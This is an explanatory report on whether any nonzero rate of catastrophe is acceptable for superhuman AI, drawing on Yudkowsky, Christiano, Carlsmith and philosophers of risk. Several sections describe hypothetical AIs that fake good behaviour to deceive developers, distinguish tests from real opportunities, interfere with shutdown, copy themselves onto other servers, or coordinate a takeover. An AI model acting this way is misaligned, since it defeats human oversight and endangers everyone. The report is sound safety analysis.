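# Whether any nonzero catastrophe rate is acceptable for superhuman AI systems

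## The question and the terms it needs

The debate over acceptable catastrophe rates for superhuman AI concerns how reliable an AI system must be before anyone may run it, when one failure could kill a large part of humanity or end humanity's control over its own future. Superhuman AI means AI that exceeds the best humans at most tasks that matter for gaining and using power. Neither such a system nor a person would come with a guarantee against causing harm on that scale. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy research office of the US Congress, a US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement. Every president has some chance of giving that order wrongly, because of a false warning or bad judgement, and the world tolerates that chance. People disagree about whether it should tolerate the same chance of catastrophe from a superhuman AI, only a much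 smaller one, or none.

Some writers hold that humanity gets only one attempt at superhuman AI and could not correct a fatal failure. Others answer that institutions have operated for decades with presidents, launch officers and pilots who might make mistakes. Both could be right, because a failure that leaves no one alive to correct it differs from failures spread over many people and many years.

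By late 2026 AI systems do research-level work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Developers acknowledge some risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding models rates the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment failures, in which an AI acts on aims its makers did not intend, as "low rather than very low".

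### What counts as a catastrophe

In this report, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or worse that results from a decision or action, so a mistaken nuclear launch qualifies but an asteroid strike does not. After some catastrophes, people can still find the fault and do better. A limited nuclear exchange that killed ten million people would be one of the worst events in history, but governments could still rewrite their launch procedures afterwards. A catastrophe is irrecoverable if humanity cannot correct the mistake and try again, either because it is extinct or has permanently lost control. This does not depend on the number of deaths, since permanent loss of control to an AI would be irrecoverable even if nobody died on the day it happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate arguments about catastrophic harm from reversible and irreversible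 threats.

*Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives an older, broader definition of a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are "not willing to let it happen even a single time". Christiano's example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Everyone except the people involved can recover from this, since engineers can find the defect and repair the rest of the fleet. It still counts as a catastrophe under this definition because people refuse to accept it, whatever its size.

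Christiano bases a test for learning systems on this. An agent works through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what the agent observed and did. An oracle, in the simplest case a human, labels a transcript catastrophic if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. During training, developers may consult the oracle freely about real or invented transcripts. Once the agent is acting in the world, there is no time to consult it, and a single catastrophic transcript means failure. The test gives two numbers for the learning method, the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward if no such failure occurs.

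Refusing to let an event happen even once is different from refusing any chance that it will happen. Christiano starts from the first kind of refusal but ends up scoring systems by a probability. Most people would not agree to a single crash of the plane they are on, but they still board planes. So the definition alone does not imply that only a zero catastrophe rate is acceptable.

The setup also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post pointed out that this cannot hold if the oracle evaluates only outcomes, because some environment could cause any given disaster regardless of what the agent does. The oracle must therefore evaluate the decision too, which is a good reason to define "catastrophe" in terms of a decision or action, whether a president or a machine makes it.

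### Why a rate needs a unit

A catastrophe rate is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of exposure. If two people leave out the unit, they can agree on the number and still differ about the danger by a factor of a million. Drug safety specialists routinely deal with this problem. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide to judging whether a medicine caused a reported harm, prescribes a binomial calculation when the denominator is the number of patients. This calculation treats each patient as one yes-or-no trial. When the denominator is the number of patient-years, the guide prescribes a Poisson calculation, which treats the harm as something that can happen at any moment of exposure.

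For AI, the exposure could be a decision, a system-year (one copy running for a year), or the whole transition to superhuman AI, treated as a single event. Confusing these units makes the comparison with a president misleading. Suppose that a president faces ten launch decisions in a term, that an AI makes a million decisions a day, and that both have a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic error per decision. If n independent trials each fail with probability p, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)^n. The president therefore has about one chance in 100 million of causing a catastrophe per term. For the AI, n is 365 million in a year, so (1 − p)^n is about 0.69 and the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 31%.

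That example is unfair to the AI in one respect, because nearly all of its million decisions, such as how to word an email or which file to open, could not kill anybody. A fair count would include only decisions that could cause a catastrophe, and their number depends on how much power the system has. Daniel Ziegler, an AI safety researcher interviewed in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), thought that a really intelligent system with basically any influence on the world could, if it wanted to, probably cause "irrecoverable catastrophes in small numbers of actions". He concluded that such a system probably has to get things right every time, or almost every time.

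The formula also requires p to stay the same from trial to trial. If it varies, the power becomes a product, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, and survival over a long series depends on how fast the individual chances of catastrophe shrink. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay about irreversible failures, applied this to the transition as a whole, arguing that a second and a third dangerous system will follow the first and that the risk from each has to fall faster than 1/n. For example, if successive systems carry chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, humanity has a 1% chance of getting past the first 99. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it has at least an even chance of getting past all of them, however many there are.

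The rule of three works in the opposite direction, from a record without failures to an upper limit on p. If n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) notes that the standard formula for confidence bounds fails when no failures have been observed, and describes the rule as a simple approximation that is very accurate for large n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives the rule by finding the largest p that still gives a 5% chance of no failures in n trials, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n.

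According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators prescribe the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about one in 1,000 patients. If the true rate were above that limit, a trial of this size would have no cases less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the drug's rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the drug beforehand. By the same arithmetic, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion per decision takes about three billion independent decisions without a failure.

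### Frequency and credence

In all of these calculations, p is the frequency with which something happens over many repetitions. Language models have such frequencies because they sample their outputs, so the same prompt can draw a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a given query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They found many queries for which it was below 1% but not zero, including some prompts that the model refuses most of the time. They calculate the risk for a whole deployment with the product formula, in which the chance of at least one bad output over n queries is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). Evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a behaviour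 that never appears in testing can be almost certain to occur in use.

A credence is a degree of belief. Someone who puts a 1% chance on a model being dangerous usually means that it would probably never misbehave but they are not sure, not that it misbehaves in one decision out of a hundred.

The difference appears when a system makes many decisions. A hypothetical error-prone model makes a catastrophic mistake in 1% of its decisions, independently each time. The makers of a second, suspect model are 99% sure that it is entirely safe, but it may instead have a hidden aim that it will act on at the first real opportunity. For a single decision that offers such an opportunity, the risk is 1% with either model. Over 100 such decisions, the error-prone model has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the risk from the suspect model stays at 1% because it either has the hidden aim from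 the start or never does. In testing, about 300 trials would expose the error-prone model with 95% probability, but no number of trials would expose the hidden aim if the suspect model could tell a trial from a real opportunity.

Physicists faced this distinction before the Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Edward Teller worried that a detonation might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* recounts that his colleagues later described the danger very differently. Arthur Compton recalled a probability of three parts in a million, while Hans Bethe, who had done the first calculations, wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Bethe's statement is correct as a claim about frequency, since a million such bombs would not have ignited the atmosphere once. But the calculations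 might have contained a mistake, and in 1945 that possibility should have kept anyone's credence in ignition above zero. One of the physicists asked the mathematician R. W. Hamming to check the arithmetic. Hamming remembered telling him that it appeared correct, but that he could not vouch for the formulas describing how oxygen and nitrogen behave, because nobody could run experiments at the energies needed.

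Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put Hamming's kind of doubt into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. A report that announces a risk of one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the chance of X given A. What a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, then the second term alone is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same correction would hardly matter if the calculated risk were 10%. It dominates only when the calculated risk is very small, as it would be in any argument for a very low catastrophe rate.

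Most of the numbers people give for catastrophe from superhuman AI are credences, since no such system has a record to count. The president's error rate is also largely a credence, because no president has yet launched nuclear weapons by mistake and there have been few presidents. Such numbers can still be useful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also lacked large statistical trials, and argues that when a choice is unavoidable, people have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements.

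### The main answers

Zero tolerance is the position that no chance of a given outcome is acceptable, whatever the benefit. Applied to irrecoverable catastrophe, it rules out any superhuman AI that carries such a chance. Others would accept a nonzero rate low enough for the benefits to justify. A third position uses the human baseline, which is the rate at which humans in a comparable post cause the same kind of harm. By this standard, an AI could hold a president's authority if it were no more likely than a president to start a nuclear war by mistake. Some would say that nobody can settle the question until someone can measure the rates.

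## The argument that the first dangerous attempt must succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, is the best-known defender of the view that humanity gets only one attempt. He stated the argument briefly in 2022, as the third item in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, and defended it at length in May 2026 in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. AGI and ASI stand for artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. He calls the attempt the first critical try, the first time anyone operates an AI that could disempower humanity if it tried, so that failure leaves no second attempt.

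### The premises

The argument starts from the premise that, at some level of ability, an AI whose aims conflict with human survival can kill everyone. Yudkowsky describes several abilities, any one of which would be enough. For example, an AI could design molecular machines and pay someone over the internet to assemble the first ones, or it could build a more intelligent successor and run it on computers it has hacked.

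Developers cannot test a dangerously capable AI without running one, and if its aims are bad, the test may cause a catastrophe. They can safely experiment only on weaker systems, so what they learn has to carry over to the stronger one. Yudkowsky expects that much of it will not. A weak AI that reasons correctly will see that it cannot overpower humanity, which gives it a reason to behave well whatever it wants, just as a thief might leave ten dollars alone and wait for a billion. A strong AI no longer has that reason. Some faults may also appear only in capable systems. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this fault appears about midway through the sequence of faults, about half of them will first appear after AIs have started to deceive.

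The last premise is that people cannot try again after a failure, and in 2022 Yudkowsky attributed nearly all of the danger to this. He does not think that alignment, or giving an AI the aims its makers intend, is impossible. He wrote that people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work if they had unlimited retries, and that they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future.

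A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that the last premise adds nothing, because extinction is irreversible whether an asteroid, a warming climate or an AI causes it. Another commenter replied by distinguishing a critical try from a time limit. People who see an asteroid early enough can send a mission, learn from its failure and send another, but a failed attempt at superhuman AI produces something that can stop them from trying again.

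### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky uses three historical failures to answer people who think some precaution removes the danger. One was the loss of NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander. Its designers had foreseen that it might develop problems nobody could go and repair, so they built it to accept new software by radio. The lander had worked on Mars for six years when, on 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to prolong its battery's life by changing how it discharged. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

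A repair channel helps with every fault except one in the channel itself. For an AI, the channel would be people's ability to switch it off or retrain it. One commenter pointed out that an AI, unlike a lander, might deliberately interfere with that ability. Another thought Viking was a poor example, because people on Earth made the mistake and more careful checking would have caught it.

Yudkowsky uses the loss of Mars Observer to illustrate the limits of testing. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost it 11 months later, shortly before it was due to enter Mars orbit. In his account, a valve leaked propellant vapour during the flight, and the vapour exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no ground test had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

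The investigations' findings differ slightly from this account. According to JPL's *Potential causes of the loss of Mars Observer identified*, controllers lost contact with the probe on 21 August 1993, around the time it was pressurising its propellant tanks and three days before it was due to fire its main engines. The probe had switched off its transmitter to protect it from the shock, so it sent no data about the failure. The official inquiry, NASA (1993), lists oxidiser leaking through check valves as the most probable cause. Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* adds that the fuel side of the propulsion system probably ruptured, and that the escaping gas and liquid would have set the spacecraft spinning.

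The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that engineers had intended the valves to work for five days close to Earth. In February 1992 managers decided to leave the tanks unpressurised until the probe neared Mars, because early pressurisation had caused problems on other spacecraft. The valves then had to hold for 11 months in much greater cold. This history supports Yudkowsky's argument better than his own account does, since a lesson from other spacecraft led to the decision that probably destroyed this one. But it also suggests that someone could have found the fault before launch by comparing the five-day specification with the 11-month flight.

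Yudkowsky uses his third case as an example of experience teaching the wrong lesson. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that he thinks would easily have held in the First World War. The line had gaps, including the Ardennes forest. French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days to cross the forest, and more probably a week, which would give them time to move troops up. In May 1940 German forces got through before the French could respond, and France fell. Yudkowsky also uses the case to argue against people who expect gradual progress to give enough warning. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France did not have time to rebuild its defences between their arrivals.

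Historians mostly reject this picture of the Maginot Line. They now look to the battles in Belgium and the Netherlands to explain the defeat, according to Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line*. In HowStuffWorks' *Why the Massive Maginot Line Failed to Stop Hitler*, the military historian Robert Kirchubel says that the forts did their job, which was to stop an attack in the style of the First World War. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quoted the historian Bret Devereaux to argue that the Line existed to push a German attack into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it. The commenter added that France wanted one decisive battle instead of years of attrition, and got one, with less than half the casualties it had suffered in the First World War. In Unseen Histories' *What Was The Maginot Line?*, the historian Kevin Passmore attributes the Allied advance into Belgium largely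 to a rejection of defensive thinking, which also conflicts with the story of a country hiding behind its forts.

The Ardennes part of the example still holds despite these objections. History Hit's *3 Graphics That Explain the Maginot Line* accepts that the planners wanted to divert an attack through the Low Countries, but notes that this does not explain why they overlooked a fast advance through the forest. According to a book review in Small Wars Journal, the French and the Belgians believed the Ardennes was effectively impassable. A reply to the commenter pointed out that war games had revealed the danger and that the French high command had dismissed it. So France did lose a war it could not replay, partly because of a mistaken belief about how fast an army could advance through the Ardennes. The forts themselves are weaker evidence that France had learned the wrong lesson.

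Germany's plan was also a single attempt, and it worked. Another commenter observed that one side usually wins a war, so a contest that nobody can repeat need not be especially hard. Spaceflight is hard for reasons of its own. A former aerospace engineer in the comments said that until about 2009, around half of cubesats (small satellites that university teams and companies build from off-the-shelf parts) never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. The share later dropped to around 20%. The engineer attributed this mostly to companies that launched many copies of one design and to suppliers whose parts had flown before, which let later teams benefit from other people's earlier attempts.

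### Carlsmith's four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

People sometimes succeed at a complex technical task on the first attempt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Engineers manage this by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one until they are confident enough to go ahead. A core part of the worry about AI must therefore be that no safe setting is similar enough, which is separate from the claim that failure is final.

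Carlsmith also points out that a "critical try" need not be likely to end in disaster. Someone makes a critical try with respect to an assumption whenever they act on it and being wrong would be disastrous. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water contains no deadly poison, since the drinker could not learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith's larger example is a small, novel science experiment near a supervolcano. If it somehow set off an eruption that caused human extinction, nobody could correct the error, but that need not be especially worrying if the evidence makes such an eruption extremely unlikely. Anyone who wants a failure never to happen also has to avoid it on every try, so the first try is not special in this respect.

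A risky attempt can also succeed without special skill. Suppose developers cannot tell whether an AI is scheming, which means faking good behaviour to gain power later. Their training methods may simply not produce schemers, in which case the AI was safe all along. Deploying it could still have been unacceptably risky, given what the developers knew.

Carlsmith defines when a first critical try happens in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of one AI or a set of AIs to disempower humanity. Until AIs have this advantage, a takeover would fail. Once they have it, people are safe only if the AIs choose not to attempt one. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

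| Kind of advantage | Meaning | What a disaster requires | How far people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | That agent tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordination | A set of AI agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder; people can rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and can hinder coordination |
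| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose control if a set of agents all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | All of them seek power within that period | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Humanity would lose control if a set of agents all sought power over a long period, even without coordinating | All of them seek power at some point in that period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

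Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as one agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome in the world. A million copies with one goal could therefore hold a unilateral advantage. He thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from ever having one, by spreading power widely and improving defensive technology. This would be difficult if one AI could improve or copy itself much faster than everyone else could respond.

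Using AIs to keep other AIs in check may itself create a coordination advantage. People may need a superhuman AI to defend their computers against a superhuman hacker, or to supervise another AI whose work they cannot follow. If agents B, C and D are all that holds back agent A, the four of them could take over together. Carlsmith lists some ways to reduce this dependence, such as software that does not act as an agent and tools whose properties humans can verify. People could also deny AIs any unmonitored way to communicate. He still thinks some set of AIs will probably have a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about what would follow because he expects superintelligences to make bargains with one another that leave humanity out.

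AIs that cannot communicate may still seek power at about the same time. A war or natural disaster could make a grab for power more likely to succeed for many of them at once, and if one AI rebelled openly, others might join in. People have a better chance of regaining control if more time passes between attempts. If one AI escapes and copies itself onto servers in one country, and a second does the same elsewhere six months later, people may have regained full control before the second escape. They have much less chance of that if only a few days pass.

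Carlsmith concedes that the first critical try may have no clear date. An attempt at takeover succeeds with some probability, so there may be a series of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last. One reader argued for dropping the phrase, because nobody can reliably identify such a try in advance. An AI might fail to notice that it could win, so humanity could pass its first critical try with a malevolent AI still running, and die a few tries later. Another reader doubted that the decisive moment has to involve a strategic advantage. People might make unaligned AIs essential to the world economy and realise their mistake too late to undo it.

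### How much weaker systems can teach

Carlsmith does not try to settle whether people can learn enough about an AI's motives while the stakes are low. Researchers have argued about this for at least ten years. In March 2016, someone suggested to Yudkowsky that they could at least agree that the question of which alignment problems would be hard was empirical. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he worried about whether anyone could test their disagreement before what he called the "mission-critical stage".

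In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. He writes that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, and standards, which they cannot yet meet, for understanding the inside of a model. He also doubts that developers face a drastic leap from weak AI to strong AI, because they can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

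Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance too, and he rejects Yudkowsky's argument about the faults that appear after it. He argues that if researchers fail to solve deception, everyone dies whatever the later faults are, and if they solve it, they can then study those faults. This answers the worry that deception would hide the later faults, though some might still appear too late for another reason, such as a sudden jump in capability.

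Christiano argues that engineers usually solve problems because failures force them to, but that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described a similar institutional failure at Chernobyl. At least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how that type of reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities considered a technical fix too expensive and relied on a rule in the operating manuals, but the control system did not display the value operators needed to follow it.

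Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that talk of a first critical try plays down the importance of trial and error on noncritical tries. He restated his view under the 2026 essay, arguing that each level of AI capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people can substantially change that probability by working with weaker AIs. They can do alignment research on those AIs, use them to do more of it, and harden the world against attack. The benefit depends on how much time developers have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. Marks expects a finite number of these rounds, ending either in catastrophe or in AIs that can be trusted to manage everything afterwards.

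Yudkowsky replies that he never denied the value of such learning. NASA had learned from its earlier probes, and Mars Observer might have failed sooner without that experience, but NASA had not learned enough. One commenter who took his side gave the example of a painter who asks whether her sales will cover the month's rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question. Another commenter checked the 2022 list to see who had misrepresented whom, and found that Christiano had mildly exaggerated Yudkowsky's pessimism about experiments and that Marks had described it accurately.

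The dispute is therefore about how much of what is learned from weak systems carries over to strong ones, which neither side has measured. Yudkowsky thinks the step from harmless AI to AI that could kill everyone obviously changes far more than the step from NASA's test chambers to space, which was enough to lose a probe. This comparison is a good reason to expect surprises, but it gives no estimate of how likely a fatal one is. One of his critics in the comments similarly complained that nothing in the essay establishes how much carries over.

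Gradual progress helps only if the earlier steps make the later ones safer. A commenter illustrated this with the worry that preceded the Trinity test. If a bomb of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere, first testing bombs with a tenth and then a fifth of that yield does not make the full-sized bomb safe. People who rely on gradual progress in AI need to explain why their smaller tests are more informative than those smaller bombs would be.

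Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, distinguished between whether an attempt is a first try and whether it is critical. An attempt is a first try to the extent that it differs in important ways from earlier attempts. If ten identical space capsules have carried astronauts to the International Space Station and back, the eleventh flight is hardly a first try, even with a new crew. An attempt is critical if its failure would be unacceptable. Developers could make the launch of a superhuman AI less of a first try by running very realistic tests, as long as the AI could not tell them from real use. They could make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and backup that limit the damage if the AI turns out to have bad aims.

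Kokotajlo doubts that companies will do enough of either. An AI, unlike a rocket, can try to work out whether it is being tested. He also expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If there were only two tries, each with an independent one-third chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies continue as they are, mainly because they are racing each other. His overall estimate of doom is lower, because governments might agree on good rules.

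The danger of a first failure also depends on how an unaligned AI fails. One commenter argued that if it schemes for power, people may be unable to recover from the first serious failure. If it cheats on its tasks or pursues its goals clumsily, people can survive the failure and correct it. A scheming AI's first takeover attempt might fail, and people could learn from catching it. But if nobody noticed the attempt, or if the AI had already copied itself somewhere else, it could try again, and people would have to stop every attempt to prevent a takeover.

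### Irretrievability and acceptable risk

Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith all accept that some failures with superhuman AI could be final. A final failure is worse than others because humanity loses everything it could have done afterwards, and nobody can use the failure to improve the next design. Losing the chance to retry makes a large difference even if engineers would learn nothing from their failures. Suppose a project fails half the time, independently on each attempt, and its engineers can try ten times. The chance that all ten attempts fail is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. With only one attempt, they would have to cut the failure rate from one in two to about one in a thousand to be equally sure of success.

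The engineers cannot determine from this arithmetic whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure is acceptable. Nor can they determine it from the finality of the outcome, because a poisoned bottle of water would be just as final for the person drinking it, and people drink bottled water every day. Rejecting every nonzero chance of failure requires a further premise about which risks people may take, as does accepting one in a thousand.

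In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, if it could carry out a task big enough to stop others from building a lethal one. He was comparing this risk with the near-certain death he expected from the methods then available. His case against building superintelligence therefore depends heavily on how likely he thinks failure is. Someone who put the chance of failure at one in a million could agree with him that a failure would be final and still decide to go ahead.

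## What refusing all risk could mean

People who reject any nonzero catastrophe rate could mean at least three things. They could mean that the probability of catastrophe must be exactly zero. They could mean that avoiding catastrophe takes priority over every other good, so that no cure and no amount of wealth can justify any extra risk of it. Or they could mean that an AI must never choose to cause a catastrophe, although it might still cause one by accident. An AI that launched missiles because it misread a radar signal might meet this last demand, but it would fail the demand for zero probability.

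### A probability of exactly zero

No physical system can guarantee zero risk. Stray radiation can flip a bit in a processor, an operator can type the wrong command, and a thief can copy a model and retrain it. Even a mathematical proof that a program behaves safely would leave some risk, because the machine running the program might not match the proof's assumptions. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that nearly every claim about the world has a nonzero probability, given what a person knows. Someone who refused to take any chance of breaking a promise could do nothing, because any action might break a promise they had made and forgotten.

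Giving up AI would not bring the probability of catastrophe to zero either. People would still have nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses, and they might die in a war or pandemic that a superhuman AI could have prevented. If one company stopped, a less careful one might continue. A rule that allows only options with no chance of catastrophe therefore excludes every option, including a ban on AI.

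Defenders of the rule could limit it to catastrophes caused by someone's own technology, so that a company that built no AI would comply. But the rule would still forbid much vaccine research, since an experiment on a virus has some chance of starting a pandemic. People also take small risks with other people's lives every day. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which is permissible even though the driver might kill a pedestrian. Carlsmith's bottle of water, which might contain poison, is a similar case.

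Since every option carries some chance of catastrophe, an obvious repair is to choose the option with the smallest chance, whatever else it costs.

### Priority over every other good

A consideration has lexical priority over a good if no amount of that good can outweigh it. The term comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use later letters only to break ties. People who gave this priority to avoiding catastrophe would compare options first by their chance of catastrophe, and consider health, wealth and freedom only if the chances were equal. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies the idea to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change.

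If catastrophe is treated as infinitely bad, options that carry different risks of it can't be ranked. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) gives the example of a patient who will die without treatment and a doctor with three drugs to choose from. Each drug cures the disease but may kill the patient, with a probability of 20%, 1% or one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But if death is infinitely bad, all three drugs come out equally bad, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Decision theorists can avoid this by giving each option a pair of numbers and comparing the second numbers only when the first are equal. If a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1), the drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and the safest ranks highest.

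The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach implausibly fanatical because it requires people to minimise the chance of the worst outcome, whatever else they must give up. Suppose one plan for AI carries a 1% chance of human extinction and would cure every cancer, while another carries a 0.9999999% chance and would cure none. People who gave survival lexical priority would have to choose the plan without the cures. Two plans almost never carry exactly the same chance of extinction, so the cures would almost never affect the choice.

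This priority also would not always favour caution about AI. If superhuman AI lowered the total chance of extinction by one in a billion, perhaps by preventing pandemics, people would have to build it even if it made everyone's life miserable.

Huemer argues that anyone who believes in such a priority must decide how to treat actions that might violate it. Forbidding them whenever there is any chance of a violation is far too restrictive, but forbidding them only when a violation is certain makes the priority useless, because almost nothing is certain. That leaves a threshold, a probability t between zero and one. If an action's chance of catastrophe is above t, no benefit can justify it, and if the chance is below t, a large enough benefit can. This rule becomes problematic when people take more than one risk.

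### How permitted risks add up

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He believes it is right to kill someone who is attacking others on purpose, but absolutely wrong to kill someone who endangers them innocently, and he cannot tell which the skiers are doing. Suppose he may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is at most 1%, and each skier has an independent 0.9% chance of being innocent. He may then shoot either skier alone, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − (1 − 0.009)², or about 1.8%.

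The marksman might answer that each shot is a separate act. But a very good marksman might hit both skiers with one bullet, and that single act would carry the whole 1.8% risk. It would then be permissible to kill the skiers with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe.

An AI regulator could face the same problem. Suppose it licenses any system whose lifetime chance of causing an irrecoverable catastrophe is below one in 1,000, and every developer submits a system whose chance is one in 2,000. If the systems fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe among n of them is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^n.

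| Licensed systems | Chance of at least one irrecoverable catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

Every licence complies with the rule, but three systems together already carry more risk than the regulator would accept from one. The total risk would be lower if the systems shared a single possible flaw, because they would then fail together or not at all.

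The regulator could instead apply the threshold to the whole series, but Huemer thinks this would forbid far too much. He imagines courts that convict people only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, convictions just inside that limit would together exceed it after about 1,000 cases, and after a million cases the courts would almost certainly have punished someone innocent. No large country could have criminal courts under this rule. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If everyone's acts count, a jury has to demand more proof because other juries have already convicted people. If only a person's own acts count, an experienced juror needs more proof than a new one.

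These objections have less force against a limit on irrecoverable catastrophe. A wrongful conviction harms one person, and a country can survive many of them, but every developer of superhuman AI puts everyone's future at risk, and humanity can lose that only once. Telling a developer that earlier projects had used up the acceptable risk would be no more absurd than telling a fishing fleet that other boats had caught the year's quota. But someone would have to set the total acceptable risk and divide it up, and if it had to cover all future systems, each would get a very small share.

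Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, also defend the threshold, but they base the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. The limit therefore applies to the risk each person faces. Each skier has only a 0.9% chance of being an innocent victim, so on their view the marksman may shoot both.

Huemer objects that a limit of this kind can favour terrible choices. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in two ways. The soldier can shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. The limit rules out the shooting but permits the missile, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%.

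Huemer points out that the defence also fails when several acts threaten the same person, so it doesn't work for extinction risk. Every superhuman AI endangers everyone alive, whereas the marksman's two shots endanger different people. Each person's risk of dying in an extinction is at least as large as the risk of extinction, so it rises with every new system, as the total in the table does.

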